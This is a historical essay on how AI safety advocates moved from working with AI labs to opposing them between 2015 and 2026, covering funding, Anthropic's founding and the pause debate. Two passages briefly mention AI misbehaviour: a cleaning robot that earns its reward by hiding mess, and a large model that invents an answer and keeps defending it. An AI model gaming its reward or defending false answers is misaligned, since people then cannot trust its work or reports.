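# How AI safety advocates moved from working with AI labs to opposing them, 2015 to 2026

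## 2015 to 2017: safety advocates and AI developers begin to work together

AI safety advocates try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence through their work, funding or campaigning. In the mid-2010s, most of them cooperated with the companies building the technology, as advisers, funders, employees and co-founders. By 2026, many were pressuring the same companies from outside through public criticism, protest and campaigns for binding limits, while others still worked inside them.

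Safety advocates usually worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or some permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Researchers may one day build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. If they do so before anyone has solved alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), the superintelligence will have aims that nobody chose, and they may not get a second attempt. Advocates therefore argue that safety work has to keep ahead of capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. They can try to influence the people doing that research through engagement, which means building good relations with the labs, or through confrontation, which means pressing the labs from outside. Between 2015 and 2017, there were few serious alternatives to engagement.

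### The advocates and their reputation problem

In 2014 a handful of small organisations did most of the work on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published his book *Superintelligence* that summer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, connected many of the groups. According to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), he co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and gave money to the Oxford and Berkeley groups. He was also an early investor in the London AI company DeepMind, and later questioned his investments in AI companies.

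More money was coming from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its largest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which helped the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, was slow to take up AI safety. In 2014 he said he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to do good for the far future. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that his view changed partly because he kept thinking about the subject and partly because deep learning was suddenly making progress on many unrelated tasks at once.

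These groups lacked standing among the people who built AI. Nate Soares, who left Google for MIRI and became its director in 2015, wrote that before Bostrom's book, long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI were "simply not a part of mainstream discussions". As late as 2017, a commenter on a blog post about OpenAI reported that most machine learning researchers thought people who worried about superintelligence were "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another commenter disagreed, saying that former colleagues at a machine learning startup had debated the problem over lunch, but that their models struggled with simple language tasks and the danger looked far off. Both accounts are anecdotes, but even the friendlier one describes people who saw no reason to change what they were doing.

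For anyone who saw alignment as a technical problem, this was both hurtful and a practical obstacle. The people best able to solve the problem mostly worked in AI departments and labs, and a solution would help only if the people building AI adopted it. MIRI had already begun to adjust. In 2013 it shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research, and its relations with AI researchers improved in the same period, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

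### Puerto Rico, January 2015

MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) dates the turning point to a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, gathered about 80 people for the event, named "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". To encourage candour, the organisers excluded journalists and imposed Chatham House rules, under which nobody could pass on a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. A lab director might want such protection before discussing whether his own work could end badly.

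The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the event's scientific committee, five of them from Google or Microsoft. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. The other two were Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and CSER paid for the conference and helped to organise it.

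The programme began with less contentious talks on AI and the law, jobs, and when human-level AI might arrive. On Sunday afternoon, a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" took up an old worry of the MIRI circle, that AI systems could design ever more capable successors in a runaway process. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks. Legg, a founder of the world's leading AI lab, then joined a panel with Yudkowsky, the best-known alarmist on the subject, to discuss whether anyone could contain such a system or make it friendly. A few years earlier, most AI researchers would have considered that question science fiction.

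The guests in the group photograph include Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year; Paul Christiano, who later became a safety researcher there; Soares; and Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts. Some of them later took opposing positions on what to do about the labs.

### What the open letter asked for

The conference produced an open letter, which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduces in full. In most of it, the signatories praised AI, describing steady progress and huge potential benefits and calling the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They recommended more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and attached a list of research priorities, from computer security to economics and law.

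The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down, submit to regulation or refrain from building anything. The letter itself does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". MIRI's concerns appeared in the attached priorities document. As Soares noted in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, that document extensively cites a technical agenda he and his colleagues had written for the conference.

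The text was mild and therefore easy to sign. By 11 January, more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including DeepMind's three founders, Norvig, Horvitz, Stephen Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, that the signatures eventually numbered in the thousands and that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. This is the organiser's own account, and signing an uncontroversial text is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. The signatures did, however, make the subject respectable, which was much of the aim.

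The restraint was partly tactical, but many of those involved also believed they had plenty of time. An article about the letter, carried by Cambridge's humanities research centre (CRASSH), put human-level AI "decades away, or possibly even centuries". The advocates also did not want the state to step in. When Open Philanthropy explained its part in funding the research that followed, it listed "counterproductive regulation" among the risks of drawing attention to the field, and said it expected such grants to make that regulation less likely on balance. The legal session at the conference opened with the question of how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers".

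In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Conn counted Hassabis, Norvig and Facebook's Yann LeCun among more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers who signed. The advocates and the companies' scientists could campaign together for this ban because armies and arms firms, rather than AI companies, made and used most of the weapons.

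### Musk's ten million dollars

Respectability quickly brought in money. CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that Musk was giving $10 million for a grants programme under the Future of Life Institute. The advocates' arguments had already worried Musk, and the endorsement of AI researchers moved him to donate. He explained, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

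Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million and kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme for later (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund proposals that would otherwise have been turned down.

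Some of the money went to groups already working on AI safety. MIRI received $299,310. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a grant of $49,310, enough with a smaller Oxford grant to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for Bostrom's institute and CSER together. But much of the money went to established academics, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association. Open Philanthropy valued the round partly because it was the first explicit attempt to pay mainstream academics to study the subject. It also noted that relatively few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, possibly because some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out over the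 small budgets.

The people with the most experience of large neural networks increasingly worked at companies. A $100,000 grant would not persuade them to leave, but safety researchers could join them there.

### Researchers move into the labs

OpenAI gave safety advocates a second lab to work with. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to spread the benefits of AI widely. They intended it as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

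Some of the same people worked with both the funders and the labs. In the first half of 2015, Dario Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and helped review the first applications for Musk's money. By March 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI and still an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Christiano, who led one of the winning projects in the 2015 round, also held both roles by March 2017. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and one of the local organisers in Puerto Rico, took up safety research at DeepMind in the same period, as did Jan Leike, who came from Bostrom's institute.

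Amodei and Christiano also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists as a landmark of 2016. Its six authors came from institutions that were competing for the same staff: three were at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. The paper mostly set aside superintelligence and described five faults that engineers could study in existing systems. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or earn its reward by hiding the mess. It might need more human supervision than anyone has time to give, try something dangerous in order to learn, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in. Christiano and another co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. The paper gave the advocates what they had wanted since 2013, a version of their problem that machine learning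 researchers could take up without embarrassment and that had the backing of researchers at rival labs.

### Open Philanthropy buys a seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed funding that OpenAI could spend as it liked, along with a board seat for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

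Open Philanthropy (2017) expected its funding of OpenAI to help mainly through the partnership, and only secondarily through whatever OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that a few companies were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that they employed the best researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit this description. Such companies would decide whether safety research had an institutional home and whether other scientists took it seriously. If transformative AI came within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked on risk alone. Since nobody could plan ten years ahead in this field, it thought being close to the leading developers was better than betting on one line of research.

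At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, Open Philanthropy considered this disagreement more or less settled, but it expected others.

At the foot of the grant page, Open Philanthropy voluntarily disclosed its ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field. But Open Philanthropy had also written that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that mattered rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Because two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, the judgement was not independent, though it may well have been right. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic,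 and Karnofsky eventually joined it.

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected to the deal in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat a bargain, since $30 million was about 3% of what OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most likely the approval of Open Philanthropy, the most important funder in AI safety. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A newcomer deciding a year later where to give or work would take it as an endorsement.

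Hoffman made a broader case against OpenAI in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. If OpenAI's research did lead towards superintelligence, he argued, a second strong lab would end DeepMind's comfortable lead and start a race, in which each developer would be less cautious for fear that a more careless rival would get there first. Publishing the results would bring in more rivals. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-term problem. He granted that Christiano and others at OpenAI were doing real safety work, but could not see why it belonged in the same organisation as the capabilities research.

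Several readers objected. One, writing as Aceso Under Glass, disclosed a friendship with someone close to both organisations and argued that OpenAI had little need for anyone's endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted. Another suggested that OpenAI's pledged funding was not the same as cash in hand, so $30 million might be a substantial sum to a young lab after all. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because the grant would then materially enlarge an organisation that increased the danger. His dilemma is persuasive if OpenAI was harmful on balance, but Open Philanthropy denied that it was.

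Defenders of the grant have since said a little about what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. In comments on an effective altruism forum, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" on the board and had nudged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time thinking about them. Moskovitz thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, it would have raised its next round of money sooner. He remembered Altman's invitation to take part as relaxed, with no hard feelings if the answer was no. Karnofsky conceded to Patel that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and he valued having had a part in its early decisions.

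Moskovitz's account answers the charge that the grant created OpenAI or sped it up much. It also supports part of Hoffman's argument, because if OpenAI could easily do without the money, it was getting something else from the arrangement, whether that was Karnofsky's advice or his organisation's reputation. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Neither man named such a difference in these defences, though Moskovitz added that he was unsure how much he could legally share.

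## 2018 to 2022: Anthropic's founding and the argument over slowing AI down

Open Philanthropy had one seat on OpenAI's board, but many more safety-minded people worked on its staff. Dario Amodei rose to vice-president of research and, with Sutskever, set the lab's research direction. His team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that learn to predict the next word of a text and can answer questions, translate and write. He resigned in December 2020, and early in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded a rival lab, Anthropic.

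### Why they left OpenAI

The parting was friendly in public. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that the group's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AI, and Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration. In the same announcement, OpenAI promoted Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, to run research, products and partnerships.

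Five months later, the Financial Times published a less harmonious account of the split. In *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, Waters and Kruppa (2021) cited two unnamed people familiar with the split and reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

The founders' early explanation was blander. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Daniela said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who already agreed with one another. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". They expected AI to keep improving as developers made models larger, and thought safety researchers should plan for that. They had been pursuing this idea inside a larger organisation and wanted one where every strategic decision served it. Neither accused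 OpenAI of recklessness when explaining the move.

In later accounts, Amodei put more weight on trust. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that the people who believed in both scaling and alignment "really trusted each other". In a later interview reported by NDTV, he added that he had doubted OpenAI's approach to responsible development. The Wall Street Journal's 2026 account, carried by To Vima and based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, was far more personal. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, Altman accused the Amodeis of organising negative feedback about him to the board, in a 2020 meeting that ended in shouting. Dario Amodei offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never again work with the co-founder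 Greg Brockman. OpenAI refused both conditions.

These accounts are compatible, since people can disagree about a company's direction and also distrust the people setting it. But the angrier details come from interviews given years later, when the two companies were bitter commercial rivals, so the material from 2020 and 2021 better reflects what outsiders knew at the time.

Some safety advocates thought less of OpenAI afterwards. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter took the departures as a sign that the lab's effect on AI risk was worse than they had believed. Another reported that Christiano had also left, and a third that Jan Leike had just joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. So the people who lost faith in one lab mostly started or joined another, and someone else took over their safety work. By June 2021, at least nine other OpenAI employees had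 followed the Amodeis, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

### The case for building what you fear

Anthropic's founders had to explain why people who worried about powerful AI should build it. They based much of their answer on how language models change as they grow. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly each time its developers double its size, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. For example, a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got such sums right 70 or 80 per cent of the time.

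Dangerous behaviour might arrive just as abruptly. Daniela Amodei gave the example that a small model tends to ramble when it cannot answer a question, whereas a large one may invent a plausible answer and keep defending it. Researchers with only small models would never come across the second problem, let alone fix it.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the argument at greater length two years after the company's founding. Some safety techniques, such as having a model criticise its own answers against a list of written principles, work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, only someone who had studied one could provide convincing evidence of the danger. And if alignment proved impossible, Anthropic would "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems.

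The founders also hoped to influence other labs and the government. Dario wanted Anthropic to be a company "that sets a good example" and to encourage other labs to do the same. Daniela had worked at the payments company Stripe, where regulators imposed many checks, and she was astonished that AI had so few. By early 2022, Anthropic's policy team, which she said had one and a half people, was helping the US standards agency NIST write a framework for managing AI risk.

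All this required capabilities research. Daniela described such work as the company's "central pillar", with safety research wrapped around it like a helix. Hoffman had asked in 2017 why anyone would put the two in one organisation. One answer, following the Amodeis' reasoning, is that safety researchers cannot examine a large model unless somebody trains one and gives them access. That is a weaker answer to Hoffman's other complaint, about the race.

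### Safety donors become investors

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 people, announced a second round of $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's largest donors and ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

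Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, but Anthropic's backers bought shares, so some of the main funders of AI safety now stood to profit from a lab's success. They could spend those profits on safety work, but they also had a financial reason to think well of the company.

The founders tried to limit the influence of profit by making Anthropic a public benefit corporation. This legal form protects a company if shareholders sue it for putting its public mission ahead of their returns. Daniela Amodei gave the example of a model that the company judged unsafe and wanted to study for longer before selling. The law would allow Anthropic to hold the model back but would not require it to. She said the structure had little effect on other decisions about products and revenue.

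### Another lab in the race

Hoffman had objected to a second strong lab, and Anthropic was a third that needed the same scarce researchers and chips. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about race dynamics, Dario Amodei called the matter "a balance". He said Anthropic should have models "reasonably close to state of the art" but should not be "racing ahead" or stirring up excitement about the latest advances.

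Because rivals help set the state of the art, a lab that promises to stay close to it has to speed up whenever they do. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and falling too far behind to do useful research.

Anthropic's early conduct gives some support to both sides. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after publicly available models had nearly caught up. It also generally avoided publishing its capabilities research. But the founders' earlier work weakens the case for doing safety research without trying to slow the race. According to The Decoder, Amodei later said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of safety research. His group wanted to train models on human feedback, found that the first GPT was too small for this to work, and built larger models.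 By March 2022, he could list comparable models at DeepMind and Google and in China, South Korea and Israel.

### Scott Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

By 2022 some advocates were asking why their movement did not oppose the labs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is read by many effective altruists, heard this question more than any other when he wrote about AI safety. He addressed it that August in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?"

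Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon doing "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace doing "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this. Two of its biggest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and safety advocates kept founding AI companies and leading investment in them. Yet many of the same people believed that unaligned AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it. They could at least glare at friends who took capabilities jobs, or lobby for rules that would hamper the industry as American rules had hampered nuclear power.

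He still advised against it, mainly because of the race. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies most susceptible to it, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their leaders might listen or their staff might grumble and quit. The lead would then pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook, that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer that OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or that Facebook got it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever "half-baked alignment measures" existed by then, even at some cost, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

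Regulation could bind Facebook as well. Alexander thought advocates might join a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives hostile to technology, or help the big companies write slow, careful rules that also kept out their competitors. But American law would not bind China, whose government treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so his third possibility was China in 2048. When he told AI policy specialists that a treaty with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

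Alexander made up the dates, but they illustrate the trade-off. Choosing Facebook in 2044 over OpenAI in 2040 allows four more years of alignment research but means a less careful builder. If those four years would improve humanity's chances by five percentage points and OpenAI's greater care would improve them by ten, shaming OpenAI would make everyone less safe. Alexander noted that a longer delay can reverse this conclusion. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, thirty years of progress might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

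He also listed what the advocates could lose by opposing the companies. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the newest models. Most potential recruits were students, academics and open-source programmers who liked AI research, and they might come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Some companies were listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence. Alexander found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim" by comparison.

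### Katja Grace's reply

On 22 December, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace (2022) answered Alexander and many others in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had spent years forecasting when powerful AI might arrive, and she asked whether people should try to delay it. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI readily agreed not to speed it up but dismissed any active attempt to slow it down.

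A double standard bothered her most. Advocates had spent some fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine. When that proved hard and someone suggested stopping people from building the dangerous kind, they replied that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have given up.

Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some of their own early experiments. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, though as far as she knew they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. She inferred that coordination does not require a treaty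 between all governments. Researchers could refuse certain work, funders could move their money, labs could agree on conditions for pausing, and public disapproval could influence all of them. These precedents show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where the expected profits are larger and a small lead may matter more.

She then used a game between two developers to question whether AI was an arms race. A developer spends one unit to build, and takes ten units from the other if the other doesn't build. In her variations, building may also destroy everything both developers own. The payoffs to one developer are as follows.

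| Choices | No risk of extinction | 50% risk if anyone builds | Certain extinction if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, rival holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| You hold back, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AI carries no risk of extinction, a developer does better by building whatever its rival does, which leads to the arms race that Alexander feared. If building makes extinction certain, it is always the worse choice. If the risk is 50 per cent, a developer does best by copying its rival, so two developers who trust each other to hold back have no reason to race.

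On these payoffs, though, building is the better choice at any risk below 45 per cent, and Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at only 5 to 10 per cent. At that level the game looks like an arms race, partly because it counts extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. She stressed that the numbers were invented and tried a more detailed model with a 7 per cent chance of doom from unaligned AI. In one version, the rival put everything into capabilities and half the benefit of your safety work carried over to its system, so your best strategy was to work only on safety and let the rival win. Other plausible assumptions gave other answers. Her models therefore undermine the confident claim that advocates must race, but they don't prove that advocates should slow down.

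Grace also rejected the idea that pressing for caution meant betraying friends. She argued that many AI researchers took the risk seriously themselves, and that none had a moral right to endanger the world. If advocates feared that the labs would retaliate, she wrote, they should say "we might get punished" and stop calling such pressure defection. She added that people outside the safety community could press for caution instead.

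That refutes the moral charge but does not resolve Alexander's practical worry, because a lab can cut off access whether or not its reasons are fair. Grace also did not show that public pressure would fall as heavily on Facebook as on Anthropic. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence. It was also unknown whether China would accept a mutual slowdown, though she observed that China was well placed to propose one if fear of China was all that kept America from slowing down.

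The value of a short delay was equally uncertain. Grace quoted Yudkowsky, who thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She replied that even a year might matter, because research would continue and governments and public opinion can change quickly. And if nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, having the more careful company build it first would hardly help.

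Grace did not ask advocates to leave the labs, and said she would "still pay a lot to be in the room" where people built AI. She tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI development were worthwhile, but above all she wanted people to stop ruling them out. She thanked Tallinn, among others, for discussion or encouragement. He had led Anthropic's first funding round nineteen months earlier.

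## 2023 to 2024: public appeals, protest groups and departures from the labs

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate 100 million people were using it two months later. In February 2023 Microsoft added a version of it to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance, and Google rushed to announce its own chatbot. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Anthropic launched Claude the same day.

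Executives were now boasting about the race that safety advocates had predicted for years. Anyone with a browser could also talk to the technology, so advocates addressing the public no longer had to start by persuading people that such machines were possible. In December Grace had asked her fellow advocates to stop ruling out a slowdown, and by the end of March more than a thousand people had publicly called for one.

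### Three appeals in spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the 2015 conference, made the first appeal. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to let outsiders verify the pause. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now." If the labs would not pause, it wanted governments to make them. It also asked for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators (Fortune, 2023).

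By 31 March the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch. It said it did not want to ban AI research or withdraw products already on sale. In response to the worry Alexander had raised about less careful rivals, it argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but conceded that the rules it wanted would take longer than that to write. A pause long enough to write them might therefore give rivals time to catch up. Tallinn gave another reason for the six-month figure on the podcast *Manifold* in April 2026. He said that, after an internal debate, the institute had set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments.

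No lab paused. Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, he demanded an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He expected a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and if he was right, the demand was proportionate. Many readers who doubted that premise saw the article only as a call for air strikes.

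On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement proposed no remedy, so lab heads could sign it and keep training larger models. It still helped campaigners, because politicians raising the subject of extinction could now cite the heads of the three leading labs.

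### People who changed their position

Tallinn had bought stakes in AI companies to influence them. In spring 2023, he said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that he had tried to invest "just enough to have a voice" without speeding the companies up. Because he was investing his own money, he could promise founders that he would back them if they turned down a lucrative contract that made them uneasy.

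By then he thought this had not worked. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He complained that people in the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem, and he was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed the pause letter. Jack Clark, one of its founders, replied that the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. (Amodei signed the extinction statement a month later, in his own name.)

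Tallinn called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, but doubted that anyone should be building such systems. He had felt torn about the company from the start, because a careful new lab was also one more competitor. He had declined a seat on its board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers could use to train a model.

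Three years later Tallinn had less faith in persuading leaders. He told Manifold that lobbying legislators had made little progress with the Trump administration, so he was turning to building public demand for rules. Anthropic had just held back Mythos, its most capable model, from general release. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that the companies would not regulate themselves, but said he had played no direct part in it. Each investor's influence had shrunk as Anthropic grew, and he did not think he could make any company do something it did not want to do. Few people have tested investing for influence as thoroughly as he has, which makes his low estimate of it more credible. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected extinction within a few years unless people kept AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He wanted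 a moratorium on training, during which people could keep using existing models.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others and had spent eight years bringing lab leaders and safety researchers together. He used to describe a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and he hoped to win by speeding up the wisdom. In 2023 he concluded that AI had advanced faster than he had hoped and that safety research and policy had advanced more slowly, so someone had to slow AI down. He and his institute believed that the lab leaders would welcome a pause but that competition stopped each of them from pausing alone, so public pressure would help them do what they already wanted.

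Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had worked part-time at Google since 2013. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but in May 2023 he announced that he had left Google and no longer believed this. He changed his mind after comparing digital models with the brain. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it instantly, which people cannot do. He said Google had behaved responsibly and that he had left so that he could speak freely. He signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter.

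Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had also expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After trying ChatGPT, he cut his estimate for superhuman AI to five to twenty years. The institute's staff consulted him on the pause letter, and he signed it, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced. He later wrote that he had looked away from the danger for years partly because it is hard to believe that one's life's work might do great harm. LeCun saw the same progress but still dismissed the fear of extinction, so ChatGPT alone does not explain why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds.

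In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication before research, reversing its 2013 move from public outreach to mathematics. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They had said at the end of 2020 that their main line of research had largely failed, but they saw little hope then of stopping AI by political means. After ChatGPT's release they saw that officials and the public would listen, and they set out to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

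### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its main idea from the pause letter. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a network of local groups that want a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems. Its members hold small protests outside company offices and commit to staying peaceful and obeying the law. They object to being called anti-AI, and many consider themselves techno-optimists.

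Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI says its leaders would not allow. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demanded a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. The group used non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors, and police arrested several members in the following years. It was also hostile to the rest of the AI safety movement, including Yudkowsky.

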